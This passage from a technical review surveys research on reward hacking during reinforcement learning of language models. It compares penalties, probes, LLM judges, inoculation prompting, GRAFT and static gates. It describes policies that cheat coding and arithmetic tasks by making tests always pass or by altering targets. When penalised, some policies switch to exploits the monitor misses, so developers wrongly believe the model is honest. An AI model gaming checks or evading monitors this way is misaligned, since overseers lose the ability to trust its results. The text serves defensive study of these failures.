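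If the monitor flags exploits no more often than honest programs, no penalty is large enough. If a static gate catches every exploit and rejects no honest program, the penalty only needs to cancel the 3.0.

### More seeds and more realistic monitors

Results varied greatly between runs with the same settings. Hacking usually either stayed near zero or jumped to 40–60%, so an average over a few runs can be misleading. The first benchmark used three runs per setting, each with a different random seed. If all three avoid hacking, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten clean runs would lower that limit to 26%.

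The researchers' follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), used ten seeds per setting and trained for twice as long. Its standard monitors were also more realistic, because the probe was trained on other data sets and the judge's prompt described reward hacking in general without mentioning this loophole.

When these monitors triggered a penalty, most runs still learned to hack. Models trained with the judge were only slightly better at coding than before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse. Ground-truth monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when their accuracy before training was lower. The judges' accuracy before training also did little to predict how well the trained models would code. Four judges performed about equally on a fixed set of programs, but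 models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, while those trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%.

The probe in the first benchmark did much better, with no hacking in any of its penalty runs. It was trained on examples of the same loophole. Wong and colleagues confirmed that a probe trained this way suppresses hacking well. Like a denylist, it works when its designers already know the exploit.

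Stronger penalties helped up to a point. Penalties half the size of the correctness reward failed to stop hacking. When penalties were twice that size and proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the policy wrote almost only wrong answers.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking without any monitor. On the standard set, where the untrained model solved 20% of problems, all ten undefended runs learned to hack. On an easier set, where it solved 49%, only six of ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This is expected, because GRPO favours exploits most on hard prompts.

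Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully prevented reward hacking without affecting performance. They tested only one small model, so a larger one might respond differently.

### A penalty triggered by an edited file

In the benchmark's second version, general-purpose monitors often failed. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that allows an exact check. The policy receives a file containing some numbers and a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98, and must add an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number once. It also receives the file that tests the expression, and submits both files. It can cheat by making the test always return `True`, or by changing the numbers or the target.

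Every exploit requires editing something other than the expression, so a program can detect it by comparing the files with the originals. This check is close to a static gate because it doesn't run the submission. It would also flag a correct solution that changed the test file harmlessly.

Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning with no defence, the model cheated on 96% of problems. They then tried several defences:

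| Defence | Information it needs | Effect on honest performance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning | A correct label for every example, once | Highest of all, about 78% solved |
| Subtracting 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from an exploit's reward of 1 | A tampering check on every submission | Recovered and kept improving |
| Instructions not to change the tests | None | Levelled off near 40%, or fell to zero with a stricter version |
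| Inoculation prompting | A description of the exploit | Fell early, then partly recovered |

All of these reduced cheating to below 20%. The penalties are surprisingly small, since an exploit still earned at least 0.25 and a failed honest attempt earned nothing. If the check catches every exploit, honest attempts earn more on average only when the policy solves more than 75% of problems with the smallest penalty, or more than 25% with the largest. The penalties probably worked because the puzzles were fairly easy for this model. On harder problems, cheating could earn more than honest attempts under the same penalties.

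The larger penalties also reduced a different kind of cheating, the use of hard-coded answers or similar tricks. The share of passing solutions that used them fell from 38% to 15% on the HumanEval programming problems and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

### Inoculation prompting and other defences without a gate

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the exploit to the prompt during training and removes the request afterwards. One prompt in the Qwen3-4B benchmark described the loophole and stated that using it would count as a perfect solution. The policy is meant to learn to cheat when told to, rather than in general. No monitor has to inspect individual programs, but someone must know enough about the exploit to write a prompt that elicits it.

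Inoculation has had inconsistent results. In *Steering RL Training*, some inoculated models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others hacked almost all the time. The prompt that protected best also harmed coding performance most. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating at test time but left the model worse at the puzzles than the penalties did.

Other methods change how the policy represents a task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a term to the training objective that keeps the model's predictions for the words of the prompt close to those of the original model, while leaving its responses free to change. The method doesn't need to identify any exploit, and it kept hacking below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

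Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, found a direction in the model's internal activations associated with taking shortcuts and reduced the advantage of programs that scored high on it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that this lowered one model's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of LeetCode problems it solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same direction only when the model writes its answers left the hacking rate at 72.3%.

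### GRAFT: learning the exploit in removable parameters

A penalty tries to stop the policy from learning an exploit. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, let the policy learn it, but in a part of the network that they later delete. Their method, published in October 2026, is called GRAFT. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" set and a "forget" set.
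2. Let the policy write programs with both sets active, and give every program its ordinary reward, including exploits.
3. Use programs that the monitor does not flag to update both sets. Use flagged programs to update only the forget set, at double strength.
4. Also train the retain set by itself, usually on separate tasks that have no known exploit.
5. After training, delete the forget set.

In the worked group, GRAFT would calculate the average from the seven unflagged programs, as exclusion does. Before dividing by the standard deviation, each honest program would get an advantage of 0 and the exploit would get +22. The update for the exploit would change only the neurons that GRAFT later removes.

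The doubling makes up for the missing update to the retain set. Without the doubling, flagging a program would weaken the push towards it and so act as a mild penalty. GRAFT avoids this because it is designed to keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on *Countdown-Code* with a Qwen3-8B model they had fine-tuned on the contaminated examples. They chose a monitor that caught every submission whose test had become trivial but missed every other exploit, such as deleting the line that requires the policy to use each number once.

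| Training | Responses that hacked |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged responses | About 26% |
| GRAFT's two sets of neurons, but no use of the monitor | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the policy stopped making the test trivial and deleted the constraint instead. The monitor flagged none of the policy's responses, so a developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

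During GRAFT training, the policy made the test trivial in up to 38% of responses. Because this exploit already earned full reward, the policy had little to gain from others, and the undetected exploits never spread. Deleting the forget set then removed the exploit it had learned. The final model solved 16 to 19 percentage points more problems than before training, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

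GRAFT's advantage was smaller in another version of the task, where only half of the prompts allowed cheating. There, inoculation prompting did equally well.

The method also worked on six toy tasks with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M. In one task, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor recognised every word except "indeed". With a penalty, the policy switched to "indeed", but with GRAFT, the final model used almost none of the four words. The result can depend on which exploits the monitor recognises, though. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable words in an arithmetic task that used the same four, the final model hacked about 60% of the time.

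Deleting GRAFT's forget set may also remove some of what the policy learned about the task, because honest programs update both sets of neurons. If the policy starts to write only exploits, it produces no honest programs to learn from. A penalty handles that case better because it makes honest attempts worthwhile.

The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, single-turn answers and simple rule-based monitors. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the results do not show how often GRAFT is the better choice. A test with a 32-billion-parameter coding agent used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, with one run per method. When told to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while the untrained model cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods had low cheating rates and the comparison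 was inconclusive.

A denylist could serve as the monitor for GRAFT, since it is also a simple rule with gaps. The training system would then have to run the programs the denylist flags, because GRAFT needs their rewards. That would give up a major benefit of checking before execution and require a sandbox strong enough to contain the exploits.

### Static gates compared with the alternatives

| Defence | Extra cost | Consistency of verdicts | Exploits nobody foresaw | Effect of wrongly flagging honest work |
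|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist gate | Parsing each program | Same program, same verdict | Misses any that use no listed construct | Loses its reward |
| Sound type or proof check | Small for type rules, sometimes minutes for a proof | Same program, same verdict, unless the check times out | Catches any that violate the stated property | Loses its reward |
| Probe with a penalty | Reading the policy's activations | Can change as the policy's weights change | Catches some | Lowers its reward |
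| LLM judge with a penalty | A model call for each program | Can vary between calls | Catches some | Lowers its reward |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none | Gives no verdicts | Depends on what the prompt elicits | Does not arise |
| GRAFT | New neurons, extra training tasks and running flagged programs | Depends on the monitor | Can suppress some that the monitor misses | Trains only the forget set |

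In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, an ordinary run used four GPUs for about three hours. A run with a probe used five for about three and a half hours, or 46% more GPU time. Most syntax rules would add almost no time to either run, but proof checks such as Lean's comparator can be much slower than a probe.

Designers can also combine these defences. Ward and colleagues suggest using some monitors to set the reward and others to decide which neurons to update. For example, a designer could give no reward to programs that fail a sound check, and use GRAFT for programs that match a less reliable rule. Designers would still need to monitor the behaviour of agents that work in repositories, because a copied fix can pass any check of the submitted code.

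Static checks are consistent, which makes them easier to debug. An engineer can rerun the check on a rejected program, find the rule that rejected it and correct the rule. But consistency also makes the check's mistakes predictable, so a policy can learn to exploit them.

### Random errors and learnable errors

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in scorers and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They distinguish random errors, which do not depend on anything in the response, from systematic ones, which depend on features such as a particular word or format.

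Random errors mostly slow learning down. Suppose a scorer randomly rejects 10% of correct programs and accepts 20% of incorrect ones. A correct program then receives an average reward of 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is Youden's index, the same quantity as $r-f$ in the penalty formula. As long as it is positive, training should still move in the right direction. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

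Systematic errors can be much worse. In an arithmetic task, a scorer accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy trained with it reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a correct scorer. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

A systematic error does little damage if the policy cannot exploit it. In another study, the programming tests accepted some wrong programs. This raised the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. The policy evidently did not learn to write such programs reliably.

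Wrongly rejecting work does less harm than wrongly accepting it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that compared the two at a Youden's index of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with no errors. Policies also learn to avoid predictable false rejections. One policy began to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected correct answers in English.

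### When a sound check holds and a denylist does not

Training against an imperfect detector can favour the exploits it misses. A sound check avoids this problem for the property it establishes, however the policy writes its programs, but it may also reject honest programs. Of public Stan models, 62% fit SafeStan with at most minor edits. If a check accepted honest programs at that rate, and rewards ran from 0 to 1, an honest program would receive 0.62 on average and an excluded exploit would receive 0. Learning would be slower, but the reward would still favour honest programs.

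This protection covers only the stated property, which is why the policy could satisfy weak Dafny contracts by returning zero. It also depends on the trusted base being correct, because an error in a type checker or proof kernel is consistent and a policy can learn to exploit it.

A denylist's average error rate can be misleading, because a list with a low average can still miss every exploit of one kind. Suppose a list catches 99% of the exploits in a sample and rejects no legitimate programs, which gives it a Youden's index of 0.99 on that sample. If the remaining 1% all use one unlisted construct, the index for that construct is zero, because the list catches none of them, and they all earn full reward. A larger penalty would not help, since the gate never applies it to these programs.

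A denylist can still be enough if the exploit depends on a construct that has no substitute, or if the substitutes are so unlikely that the policy never tries one. The second condition is hard to meet in a long training run. Each run of the later Qwen3-4B benchmark generated 102,400 programs, so an unlisted exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 per program would have a 64% chance of appearing at least once, even if training did not make it more likely.

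There is little direct evidence on how well gates withstand this pressure. Only seven of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed tested a defence against learnable errors during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models.
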